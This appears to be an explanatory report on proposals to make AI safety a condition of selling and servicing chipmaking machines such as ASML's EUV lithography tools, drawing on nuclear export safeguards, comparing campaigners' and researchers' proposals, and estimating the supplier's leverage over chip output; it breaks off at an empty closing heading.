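# Making AI Safety a Condition of Selling Chipmaking Machines: The Proposal and the Nuclear Precedent

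## What would it mean to sell chipmaking machines on safety conditions?

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialised chips, and the factories that make those chips depend on machines from a handful of suppliers. The best known is ASML, a Dutch company that alone makes the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Under one idea for making AI development safer, the suppliers, or the governments that license their exports, would require buyers to accept certain conditions before getting the machines or having them serviced, and would cut off any buyer who broke them.

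A condition of supply is a commitment that a buyer must accept and keep honoring to receive goods, parts or service. It might concern safety directly, such as a ban on using the resulting chips to train AI models above an agreed size without outside testing. Or it might concern verification, such as a requirement that a chip factory open its production records to inspectors. Nuclear suppliers have attached conditions to reactors, fuel and equipment since the 1950s, and their experience is the closest precedent for this idea.

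### From the machine to the AI model

A chip starts as part of a silicon wafer, a thin polished disc. In a fab, the factory where wafers become chips, a lithography machine shines light through or off a patterned plate (a photomask) to project the image of a circuit onto the wafer. Other machines etch the pattern and add material, and the cycle repeats for each layer. The size of the smallest features depends largely on the light, and a shorter wavelength lets the machine print smaller ones, as ASML explains in *Light and lasers*.

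Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use laser light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. They can print features as small as about 38 nanometres. *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law*, by Fomenkov, Hsu and van Es of ASML, describes how fabs print finer features by splitting the pattern over several photomasks and exposing the same wafer repeatedly. This lets immersion DUV produce fairly advanced chips, at higher cost.

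Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which eliminates some of those extra steps. This light is hard to make. A generator inside the machine fires droplets of molten tin, each about a fortieth of a millimetre across. One laser pulse flattens the droplet and a stronger one vaporises it into a plasma that emits EUV light. This happens 50,000 times a second. Early production models each had more than 100,000 parts and took 40 freight containers to ship, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

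For example, a chip used by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is made with a lithography machine that ASML sells to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which runs the fab. TSMC makes chips to other firms' designs, and its most important customer in AI is the American company Nvidia. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* lists TSMC and Samsung as producers of its wafers, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as its memory suppliers. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC also does roughly 90 percent of this packaging, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's chokepoints (the stages of a supply chain that one or very few suppliers control, with no ready substitute).

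Oracle, a cloud computing company, then buys the finished equipment and has it installed in data centres, including a site at Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, last updated in November 2026, estimates that the site has computing power equivalent to about a million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as a yardstick. It estimates the power supply for the computers at 824 megawatts and the cost at $31.2 billion. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with partnership with Oracle* mentions both training, in which a model learns from data, and inference, the running of a finished model. So four transactions separate the lithography machine from the AI model: a machine sale, a chip order, a server purchase and an agreement to use the servers.

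### Why start with hardware?

Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring computing hardware, or "compute". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for it at length. Developers had been making AI systems more capable by using more hardware. The compute behind notable systems doubled roughly every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Anyone who can influence where large quantities of chips go therefore has some influence over who builds the most capable models.

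The other ingredients are harder to control. Anyone who downloads a research paper can easily copy the algorithm in it, and the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Data spreads the same way once it is public. Civil liberties limit how far governments can control skilled people, and nobody has a good measure of talent. Chips are easier to control because each one can do only a limited amount of work at a time, and whoever holds it can switch it off. Officials can count chips and rate their speed. Large clusters need buildings, cooling and electricity on a scale that is difficult to hide, and few firms can make the chips.

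All this makes hardware easier to govern than ideas, but still not easy. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres larger than about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. They also report that Epoch AI, searching public sources for large sites, had identified facilities housing only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer following chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres. Their reasoning also applies further up the chain, to the fabs and the machines inside them.

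Hardware controls also become less effective over time. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. A finished model is even harder to control. Training one may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. The weights of the top open models (the numbers that make up a trained model) come to about a terabyte, which anyone who has them can copy. Hardware controls are therefore best used before or during training.

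### Denial, conditional supply and monitoring

Governments already decide who may buy advanced chipmaking machines. Their policy towards China is mostly denial, meaning they refuse buyers whatever those buyers promise. The Dutch government stopped granting licences for EUV exports to China in 2019. In October 2022 the United States announced a "presumption of denial" for sales of advanced equipment to companies headquartered in China, which in practice meant a ban, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

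Under conditional supply, the buyer can get the machines for as long as it keeps its commitments. If there is only monitoring, someone watches what the buyer does, but deliveries do not depend on the findings.

An invented case makes the difference plainer. Suppose that a chipmaker in a country with no advanced fabs orders one EUV machine from ASML.

Under a policy of denial, the Dutch government refuses the export licence even if the chipmaker offers to admit inspectors and sell nothing to the military. This prevents the chipmaker from getting the machine, but the government has no bargain through which to influence how the chipmaker uses the older machines it already owns.

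If the government prefers conditional supply, it grants the licence on the condition that the chipmaker reports every AI chip it makes, sells only to customers who register where their chips are, and lets inspectors check compliance. If the inspectors cannot find several thousand chips two years later, ASML stops servicing the machine and supplying spare parts until the chipmaker has accounted for the missing chips.

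Monitoring alone would involve the same reports and inspectors, and the inspectors would announce that the same chips were missing. Other governments might protest, or a court might impose a fine, but ASML's engineers would keep servicing the machines as usual.

Actual policy is less tidy than this. Even the American rules of 2022 left room for bargaining, because officials would review sales to many foreign-owned fabs in China case by case, looking at "technology level, customers and compliance plans". In February 2023 Alan Estevez, the official then in charge of export controls, expected the result to be a cap on how far those fabs could advance. Such a cap is a condition of supply, but its purpose was to limit advanced chipmaking in China, not to make AI safer. Chip sales can carry conditions too. In February 2026 Nvidia received a licence to ship small amounts of its H200 chip to particular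 customers in China, provided that the chips were first inspected in the United States. But that inspection happens once, before shipment, and does not oblige the customer to keep any promise afterwards.

Monitoring has its own precedents. An executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the US government where their large computing clusters were and how much computing power they had, but it did not make their supply of chips depend on their answers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Monitoring chips is also more common than withholding machines in proposals for international AI agreements. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations and only two include export controls on fab equipment.

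### The nuclear parallel

Nuclear technology posed a similar problem, because the equipment and material used to produce electricity can also help to produce a bomb. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the form that splits readily. Enrichment raises that share, typically to between 3 and 5 percent for a power reactor and to around 90 percent for a weapon, and the same kind of plant can do both. A bomb can also be made from plutonium, which forms in uranium fuel while a reactor is running. Reprocessing dissolves the used fuel and separates out the plutonium, which can go into new fuel or into a weapon. A country that has mastered either enrichment or reprocessing can shorten its breakout time, the minimum time it needs to make enough material for one bomb.

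Sellers of reactors and fuel therefore asked buyers' governments to promise peaceful use and accept inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, does most of the checking through a system of accounting and inspection called safeguards. A country keeps records of its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors compare them with what they find on site, using cameras and seals to cover the time between visits. Safeguards may apply only to the item a supplier has sold or, if they are "full-scope", to all the nuclear material in a country. The 48 governments that coordinate their nuclear export conditions normally require full-scope safeguards for countries without nuclear weapons, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The IAEA does the monitoring, while the suppliers control the goods that a buyer stands to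 lose.

### The buyer is not the AI developer

Sastry and colleagues liken a chip processing data to a centrifuge enriching uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. If we extend the comparison one step back, a lithography machine corresponds to the tools used to make centrifuge parts. The central difficulty with attaching safety conditions to the sale of these machines is that they are so far removed from the data processing itself.

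In the nuclear trade, the government that makes the promise is usually the one whose conduct worries the seller. ASML, by contrast, sells chipmaking machines to chipmakers, which it supplies with hardware, software and services, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. TSMC makes chips, but an AI developer several sales later decides whether to train a dangerous model, skip a safety test or release the weights, and ASML may never have dealt with that developer.

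To reach that developer, a supplier would need flow-down conditions, which a buyer must impose on its own customers. TSMC would have to bind Nvidia, Nvidia would have to bind Oracle, and Oracle would have to bind OpenAI. Each would have to check whether its customer was complying, and would risk losing a good customer by reporting a breach. Companies further up the chain also know less about how the chips are used. A data centre's owner can see that the chips are busy, but may have to inspect what the customer is computing to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work. An ASML engineer repairing a machine in Taiwan can't see what happens in the data centre.

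Existing export controls already suffer from a version of this problem. They work only if someone can check, after the sale, who is using the goods and for what, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls themselves provide no way to do this. Inspectors also can't adopt all the methods used for nuclear materials, because detectors can pick up radiation from uranium but not a crate of chips crossing a border.

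Punishing violations is also difficult. If one developer breaks a condition and the supplier responds by withdrawing service from the fab, this hurts first the chipmaker and then all its other customers, including phone makers and AI developers who kept their promises. A threat that would harm so many bystanders is hard to believe, and a developer who doesn't believe it has little reason to comply.

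Chipmaking machines keep working for years, which also makes safety conditions harder to enforce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, raises the case of a country that joins the agreement, builds up a chip industry and then withdraws, with years of production ahead of it. A supplier of machines faces a similar risk from a buyer who complies only until delivery. After that, the supplier can only withhold the parts, service and further machines that the buyer still needs.

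The same draft describes monitoring production at the fab itself as more promising, and quite feasible. Most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants support. It is therefore much more realistic to require a chipmaker to account for its own output than to require it to answer for its customers' customers. An inspector could learn from the fab's records how many AI chips left the fab and who ordered them, but not what a developer went on to train.

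## Who has proposed this, and in what form?

The idea of using ASML to restrain AI has come mainly from campaigners, bloggers and a small circle of researchers, several of whom work together. They disagree about who should set the terms: the Dutch government, the European Union (EU), a group of allied states or a new international body. They also disagree about whether buyers should be able to qualify for the machines by meeting conditions, and the simplest proposals are outright bans.

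### Banning exports

The American newsletter Slow Boring explained why ASML appeals to people worried about AI. AI labs all rely on large numbers of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. The fabs that make modern chips all use EUV lithography machines, which only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. Many of these people had feared that AI couldn't be regulated because that seemed to require regulating researchers all over the world, but a government might be able to regulate ASML instead.

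*The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage if they wanted to*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes how the EU might do this by halting exports of ASML's EUV machines and of the optics that the German company Carl Zeiss makes for them. Because both companies are in the EU, the author thought the EU could act alone. At present, however, the Dutch government, not the EU, licenses ASML's exports. The author expected fabs to keep running the machines they had, so chip production would wind down as those machines needed maintenance and parts. The author was unsure how much maintenance and how many parts they need.

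The 2026 opinion article *From Bill Gates to Bernie Sanders, most agree the AI arms race is disastrous* presents an EU ban on exporting ASML's machines as the only way to stop the AI race. According to a summary by the news aggregator AInauten, it argues that the ban could force a pause. AInauten recommended the article as an analysis of power but was sceptical of the policy. It expected a ban to hurt European industry first and to speed up domestic chip programmes in China and the United States.

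A ban denies chipmakers the machines outright, so it gives them no reason to behave better. Fewer new machines would mean fewer new chips in later years, but developers could keep training models on the chips already in their data centres.

### Conditions for ASML's customers

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, have discussed replacing the ban with a condition. The EU would tell ASML to service foundries (fabs that make chips to other firms' designs) only if they were "compliant". A foundry would be compliant if it let only compliant AI companies use its chips.

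Supporters of this idea argue that AI companies couldn't escape the condition by moving to wherever the rules are loosest, because they would need the same chips there. They are responding to the common objection that strict European rules will make AI companies leave. The EU wouldn't have to negotiate a treaty first. Because the condition applies to service as well as sales, it would also cover the machines that TSMC already owns. The proposal doesn't specify what an AI company must do to comply.

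PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, has been more specific. At a protest of around 25 people in Amsterdam on December 13, 2025, it called on the Dutch government and ASML to restrict who could buy the machines. Customers would have to sign binding agreements committing them to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all mental work. They would also have to let an independent commission verify their compliance and require the same of their own business customers.

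This is a full condition of supply, with a flow-down condition to extend the moratorium from TSMC to developers such as OpenAI. A chipmaker that refused would get no more machines, and a developer that refused would have trouble getting chips. Unlike a ban, the proposal is meant to leave chips available for uses such as medical research and climate modelling. In *Building the Pause Button*, PauseAI argues that part of the means of enforcement already exists, because ASML's machines can reportedly be disabled remotely.

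PauseAI's demand would be hard for a chipmaker to accept. The developers that buy the most advanced AI chips would have to give up their main project, so TSMC would have to choose between its machine supplier and some of its most valuable customers. Because TSMC already owns many machines, it might well keep those customers for as long as the machines kept running.

### Musk's Terafab as a target

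In 2026 the philosopher Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten, a co-author of *How to Catch a GPU*, made a related proposal in the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*. According to Paul van Gerven's *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports* (2026), they called for much broader export restrictions on ASML's machines. To buy the most advanced machines, an organisation would have to uphold the rule of law, and its work on AI would have to be peaceful, safe, sustainable and under democratic control.

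The Dutch government would have to impose these restrictions, since it issues the licences. Any organisation that failed the test could not get ASML's best machines. But the test is vague, so officials would have to decide what democratic control means for a private company. It is also unclear how they should judge a chipmaker like TSMC, which makes chips for AI developers but does not compete with them.

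The test makes more sense given that Maheshwari and Barten mainly had Elon Musk in mind. Musk, who also controls the AI developer xAI, is planning a huge chip factory called Terafab. The market first assumed an investment of about $25 billion, but according to IO+'s *Elon Musk's Terafab puts the chip sector under pressure* (2026), documents showed the cost could reach $119 billion. Intel had joined as a production partner.

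ASML has treated Musk as a prospective customer. In June 2026 it confirmed that it had invited him to speak at an internal technology conference and said the invitation was connected with Terafab. Some employees objected, NL Times reported in *ASML invites Elon Musk to internal tech event, prompting employee backlash* (2026). Musk, who expects ASML to be a key supplier, appeared by video with its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, and made the case for Terafab to ASML's staff, according to Quartz (2026).

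In some ways Terafab is a much better target for a safety condition than TSMC. Several sales between independent firms separate TSMC's machines from OpenAI's models. If Terafab made chips for Musk's own AI company, Musk would control both the factory and the AI developer and could make promises for both. A supplier also has the most leverage before it delivers the first machine, and withholding machines from a factory that isn't yet running would not interrupt anyone's supply of phone chips.

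Intel already has EUV machines, so a condition that applied only to Terafab would leave Musk free to order chips from Intel's existing fabs. The Dutch government would also have trouble explaining why Musk had to pass a test that Samsung and TSMC did not have to.

ASML seems unlikely to impose such a condition voluntarily on a customer it is courting. But refusing Terafab might not cost it much. Fouquet has warned that the project would put immense pressure on the supply chain, and if machines are scarce, ASML could probably sell Terafab's share to other customers.

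Van Gerven, an editor at the Dutch technology magazine *Bits&Chips*, replied to Maheshwari and Barten on July 9, 2026. He thought their concerns were justified, because AI was advancing faster than governments could establish democratic oversight and society was not preparing properly for the risks. But he rejected their remedy, arguing that only international agreements can put meaningful limits on AI.

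A Dutch licensing rule could not, by itself, govern what developers do with the chips they already have, but van Gerven's point is weaker as an objection to conditions in general. Governments need a reason to join an agreement and to keep to it, and access to chipmaking machines could be one. The agreement also does not necessarily have to come first. Nuclear suppliers were attaching conditions to their exports in the 1950s, before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968.

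### Conditions within an international agreement

Other researchers would make access to technology depend on promises from governments. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than individual companies, if their AI regulation met an agreed standard. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified ones. They could also refuse to export AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to those countries.

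Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) takes its name from Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. O'Keefe suggested that the United States and its allies regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and coordinate to stop outsiders from undermining these efforts, partly through export controls on AI hardware. A country that stayed out would risk losing the hardware and a share of the benefits.

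*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives chipmaking equipment a larger role. It proposes a system, called a "Compute Pause Button", that could stop any training run above an agreed amount of computing. Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI is a co-author, and Koopmanschap also wrote *How to Catch a GPU* with Barten.

Their plan includes an international body, possibly modelled on the IAEA, that would keep a register of the goods needed for advanced chipmaking. The register would include EUV machines, Zeiss's optics, chip design software, photomasks, special gases and advanced packaging equipment. Suppliers and fabs would have to declare what they held and transferred, and inspectors would check these declarations. If a company moved equipment without declaring it, or its stocks did not match its records, it could lose access to everything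 on the register.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would also use access to the machines to enforce other rules. Governments would set quotas for AI chip production, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for controlled drugs, and a chipmaker that exceeded its quota or falsified its figures could lose its supply of lithography tools. The threat is fairly direct because the firm that breaks the rule is the one that needs the machines.

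They suggest the same punishment for people who misuse finished chips or fail to register them. It works less well in these cases, because it would affect a data centre only through the chipmaker, which may have done nothing wrong.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, has the most ambitious aim. Under its draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent superintelligence until someone can build it safely, which might take decades. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a low limit given that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.

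Under the article on chip production, sales of AI chips between members would be presumed to go ahead. The draft gives no such presumption for chipmaking equipment, because AI chips are useful for only a few years while a fab can turn out new ones for much longer. Its authors also worry about members that withdraw for this reason. Countries outside the treaty could buy neither the chips nor the equipment, so the right to make chips would be a reason to join. They could also face sanctions, and action to disrupt their work if they kept developing superintelligence.

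The condition would therefore apply to governments, and a chipmaker would qualify for machines only if its government had joined. This avoids some of the problems with flow-down conditions, because each government could enforce the limits on AI developers in its own territory. But the United States and China would have to agree to the treaty first, and the authors say the political will for this does not yet exist.

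Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, has separately recommended a step governments could take before any treaty. He says they should, at a minimum, let chipmaking equipment spread only to jurisdictions likely to comply with a future verification regime. He expects a restraint on AI to be easier to verify if few places can make the chips.

Unlike an ordinary condition, this would not require the buyer's government to promise anything yet. The exporting government would have to predict how the buyer's government would behave under rules that nobody has written. Barnett also thinks that world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive verification today, though they may change their minds if they come to see it as necessary. His test might exclude the United States if applied strictly. An exporting government could make the test fairer and more useful by allowing the sale now if the buyer's government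 agreed to admit inspectors once a verification regime existed.

### Using ASML for other purposes

European writers have also proposed using the machines as leverage for goals that have little to do with safety. Anton Leicht, in *L'Europe détient la clef de la course à l'IA* (2026) ("Europe holds the key to the AI race"), complains that Europe gets very little out of ASML, while Nvidia takes most of the revenue, the United States gets the advanced AI systems, and Taiwan gains strategic influence from having the fabs. He says Washington in practice dictates Europe's strategic export policy, and he wants Europe to turn its technological advantage into geopolitical influence.

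The Dutch historian and former member of parliament Arend Jan Boekestijn proposes a specific trade in *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS* (2026). He objects to what he describes as an American decision in June 2026 not to let Anthropic supply two advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to the rest of the world. Because American companies can use better models to write software and develop drugs, he fears that their European rivals will fall behind and move their research departments to the United States.

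Under Boekestijn's proposed deal, Europe would get access to the best American models and chips. The United States would keep its access to ASML's machines, including maintenance and upgrades, and the two sides would agree on export restrictions towards China. If Washington refused, it would get no more machines. Boekestijn admits that existing European and Dutch law gives little basis for such a threat and that the United States could retaliate. If no deal were possible, he would have Europe talk to China instead and offer some ASML machines in return for critical minerals, but not machines that would give the Chinese military the fastest chips.

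This is conditional supply, so the method can serve very different ends. It could also obstruct a safety condition. Once the United States had shared its models, Europe would be bound by its promise to keep supplying the machines, and would lose its best means of pressing American developers to accept limits on training. The fallback would be worse from Barnett's point of view, since it would send equipment to China without any commitment on verification.

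The table sorts the proposals by who would impose them.

| Proposal | Who would impose it | Who would have to comply | What they would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export bans (the LessWrong post and the article that AInauten summarised) | EU | No one could qualify | Nothing would restore supply while the ban lasted |
| "Compliant" foundries | EU | Foundries and, through them, AI companies | Let only compliant AI companies use the chips |
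| PauseAI | Dutch government and ASML | ASML's customers and their business customers | Join a moratorium on superintelligence, accept verification and pass on both duties |
| Maheshwari and Barten | Dutch government | Buyers of ASML's best machines, above all Terafab | Respect the rule of law and develop AI safely under democratic control |
| Boekestijn | European governments | United States | Give Europe its best AI models and chips |
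| O'Keefe | United States and its allies | Governments | Regulate advanced AI and not undermine the members' rules |
| Barnett | Governments that control equipment exports | Governments of countries that want the equipment | Be likely to comply with later verification |
| Trager and colleagues | Certified countries, following an international organisation | Governments | Meet an agreed standard of AI regulation |
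| Al Ramiah and colleagues | International body and national governments | Equipment suppliers, chipmakers and holders of chips | Declare equipment and chips, admit inspectors and keep to production quotas |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Coalition led by the United States and China | Governments | Join the treaty, limit AI training and accept verification |

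## How much control over AI would the machine suppliers have?

People who want to attach conditions to chipmaking machines assume that buyers have no other supplier, which is true for EUV machines but not for much of chipmakers' other equipment. ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, also can't take back the hundreds that chipmakers already own. Even full control over the machines would give ASML only partial control over AI, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips.

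### Suppliers without rivals

ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, but it had 5,100 suppliers in 2025, according to its *Strategic report*. A few of them are as hard to replace as ASML itself. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machines steer it with extremely smooth mirrors made by Zeiss. Trumpf, another German company, makes the lasers that vaporise the tin droplets. An ASML division in San Diego, which grew out of the American firm Cymer, develops and builds the light source, according to *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026).

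Zeiss or Trumpf could probably stop ASML from building new EUV machines by refusing to supply it. But chipmakers buy the finished machine from ASML, so Zeiss and Trumpf could set terms for chipmakers only by getting ASML to pass them on. ASML's San Diego division can't set terms of its own because ASML owns it. The division's location matters mainly because it gives the American government legal power over the machines.

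Chipmakers have slightly more choice when they buy immersion DUV machines. ASML sells most of these, but Nikon in Japan also makes them. According to TrendForce, a state-backed Chinese programme was aiming to make around five in 2026. ASML's capacity that year was around 130.

A wafer also passes through many machines that ASML doesn't make. A coating machine spreads a light-sensitive film over the wafer before each exposure and develops the film afterwards. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company, dominates the market for these machines and has hardly any competition in those used with EUV. Tokyo Electron also competes with two American firms, Applied Materials and Lam Research, in deposition (adding thin layers of material) and etching (cutting the pattern into them). KLA, also American, leads in machines that inspect wafers for defects, and Japan's Lasertec makes a tool for inspecting EUV photomasks.

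If Lam alone demanded safety commitments from its customers, some of them would switch to Tokyo Electron or Applied Materials, although adapting a production line to another firm's machines takes time. The firms would have to demand the commitments together, or their governments would have to require all of them to do so. A joint condition could cover even fabs that don't use EUV machines, which only ASML sells, because fabs with older lithography also have to etch their wafers.

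The firms have sales that they could make conditional. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, found that export controls had kept only the most advanced equipment out of China, while the large toolmakers went on supplying the country with "vast quantities" of very capable equipment that did not count as advanced.

### Who is buying, and how many

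ASML's customers include TSMC, Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. TSMC is the largest. Almost all of ASML's sales are in Asia and the United States, and less than 1 percent of its revenue in 2025 came from Europe, Casteels notes. Chinese customers can't buy EUV machines, but they accounted for 14 percent of ASML's system sales in the second quarter of 2026, mostly of older DUV equipment.

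A condition on EUV machines would cover the memory in AI chips as well as the processors, because memory makers have used EUV more as its cost per exposure has fallen. In 2025 ASML sold €16.1 billion of machines for making processors and other logic chips, and €8.4 billion of machines for making memory, according to ASML's *Financial performance*.

ASML recorded sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025, up from 44 in 2024. In July 2026, ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 standard EUV machines that year. It planned to increase that capacity by 30 percent in 2027, to roughly 85 machines a year, and was considering another 30 percent increase in 2028, to roughly 110.

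These capacity figures leave out the newer High NA machines, which have larger optics and print finer features. ASML announced in *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) that Intel now uses them in volume production of some of its processors. ASML sold only four in 2025, so for now a condition would have to cover the standard machines to have much effect.

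Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that by October ASML expected demand to exceed its supply in both years, even with its planned expansion, and that some customers were asking about orders for 2029 and 2030. As with Terafab, the shortage makes a threat to withhold new machines more believable, because ASML could sell them to another customer.

### The machines already installed

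In June 2026 chipmakers were running 314 EUV machines and had retired another 26, according to an internal ASML presentation that Bloomberg obtained and Tom's Hardware reported on in *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*. The 92 machines that ASML sold in 2024 and 2025 make up more than a quarter of that total. Each machine that ASML delivers without conditions is one more that it can influence only through service.

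ASML's engineers work in customers' fabs, where they diagnose faults, do preventive maintenance and replace worn parts. ASML takes back used parts and reuses 90 percent of them. It also provides the software that controls the machines and helps keep them calibrated, which is difficult because a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can matter. The tin that produces the EUV light inevitably dirties the mirror that collects it, so someone has to clean or replace the mirror regularly.

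ASML reports its income from service and upgrades together. Service keeps a machine running, while an upgrade can make it considerably faster. The newest standard EUV machine prints 230 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for its predecessor, and in 2025 ASML upgraded a significant number of older machines to the new model's standard in customers' fabs.

Service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of ASML's sales, and more than that in the first nine months of 2026, including €3.3 billion in the third quarter. In its *Transcript investor call Q2 2026* (2026), ASML predicted growth of over 30 percent for the year because it had more EUV machines to service and customers wanted more output from the machines they had. Demand for upgrades made this income €300 million higher in the second quarter than ASML (2026) had expected.

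Withholding service would cost ASML more than withholding a new machine, because it could sell the new machine to someone else. If it stopped maintaining a machine in Taiwan, it would lose the service income for as long as the dispute lasted. A government that wanted ASML to enforce a condition by withholding service might have to order it to do so or compensate it.

ASML does not seem to have published figures on how quickly output would fall without service. In May 2024 Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that EUV machines need such frequent upkeep that they would quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. A chipmaker with a large stock of parts and experienced engineers could keep producing longer, and it could strip some machines for parts to keep others running.

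### What ASML can switch off, and what it can see

Bloomberg also reported a faster way to stop the machines. ASML had assured Dutch officials that it could disable them remotely if China invaded Taiwan.

A remote shutdown makes some sense in a war, when the aim is to keep an invader from using the machines. It would be a clumsy way to punish a chipmaker for breaking a safety condition, because it would immediately harm the fab's innocent customers and give ASML's other buyers good reason to disconnect their machines so that they couldn't be shut down too. Withdrawing service works more slowly, which gives the chipmaker time to fix the violation.

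ASML's ability to monitor its machines became a public issue in June 2026. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, told senior ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China, despite the export ban. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, or any component specially designed for one. It argued that nobody could secretly move, let alone run, a machine that weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

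ASML also said it could account for every installed machine through telemetry, the data the machines automatically send back. According to the internal presentation, EUV machines communicate with ASML continuously, so the company can notice if one disconnects or behaves abnormally. Customers can't take a machine apart and reinstall it elsewhere without ASML's help. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC once bought an EUV machine, but the machine never left the Netherlands.

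American officials then told Bloomberg anonymously that they had indications ASML had exported EUV-related equipment to China, including systems for transporting the machines. ASML denied this too. The officials would not show their evidence, saying it was too sensitive, and the Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had any proof.

Within a week the *South China Morning Post* was describing the accusation as a ridiculed rumour. Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, thought the more serious problem for Chinese chipmakers was that DUV machines were becoming harder to get too. By early July the Dutch government was lobbying in Washington against a bill that would ban servicing advanced machines in China. On July 15 ASML raised its sales forecast for the year and still expected about 20 percent of its sales to come from China.

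ASML's account is much more convincing than an accusation without evidence. But ASML has an interest in the answer, and outsiders have to take its word for what the telemetry shows. If a government made supply conditional on where the machines are and whether they are running, it would want its own inspectors to see the data.

Telemetry is also limited as a way to check safety conditions. It can show that a machine has gone offline, but ASML did not say the data could show whose chips a machine was printing. An inspector would still need the fab's production records to find that out.

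### Three years without new machines or service

A simple calculation can show how much difference service makes. Suppose ASML stops supplying all its EUV customers at once, as under a complete export ban. The percentages would be about the same for a single chipmaker with typical machines and orders.

The calculation starts with the 314 machines running in June 2026. With normal supply, ASML would add 85 machines in the first year and 110 in each of the next two. This follows its plans for 2027 and 2028 and assumes no further growth after that. The calculation also assumes that all machines are equally productive, chipmakers retire none of them, and the numbers change evenly over each year.

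How fast output would fall without service is a guess, so the table uses two rates. In the slower case, chipmakers have plenty of spare parts and lose 20 percent of their remaining output each year. In the faster case, they lose half of it each year.

| Scenario | Machines working after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Total output over three years, compared with normal supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
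| Normal supply | 399 | 509 | 619 | 100% |
| New sales stop, service continues | 314 | 314 | 314 | 69% |
| Service stops too, 20% yearly decline | 251 | 201 | 161 | 50% |
| Service stops too, 50% yearly decline | 157 | 79 | 39 | 30% |

If suppliers only stopped new sales, output in the first year would be just 12 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. If they also stopped servicing machines, the first-year loss would be 21 percent at the slower rate of decline and 34 percent at the faster one. If Bloomberg's sources were right that the machines would quickly stop working, the loss would be larger than 34 percent.

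Upgrades could undo much of the effect of stopping new sales. If chipmakers upgraded half of the 314 machines from 160 to 230 wafers an hour, they would gain as much output as from 69 extra machines, slightly more than ASML's capacity for standard EUV machines in 2026. Some machines may not be suitable for such a large upgrade, but a supplier that wanted to limit chip production would have to withhold upgrades as well as new machines.

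The table also doesn't show which chips would become scarce. If AI chips took up a quarter of EUV capacity when service stopped, and output then halved every year, chipmakers could still make as many AI chips as before for two years by making no other chips. They would not go that far, but they would probably favour the customers who paid most. If those were AI developers, phone and laptop makers would run short first. To slow AI in particular, a condition would have to limit how many AI chips a fab may make, not just reduce the fab's total output.

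If the cut-off didn't cover immersion DUV machines, chipmakers could also move some production to those. Developers would still have the chips already in their data centres.

### Can anyone withhold computing power?

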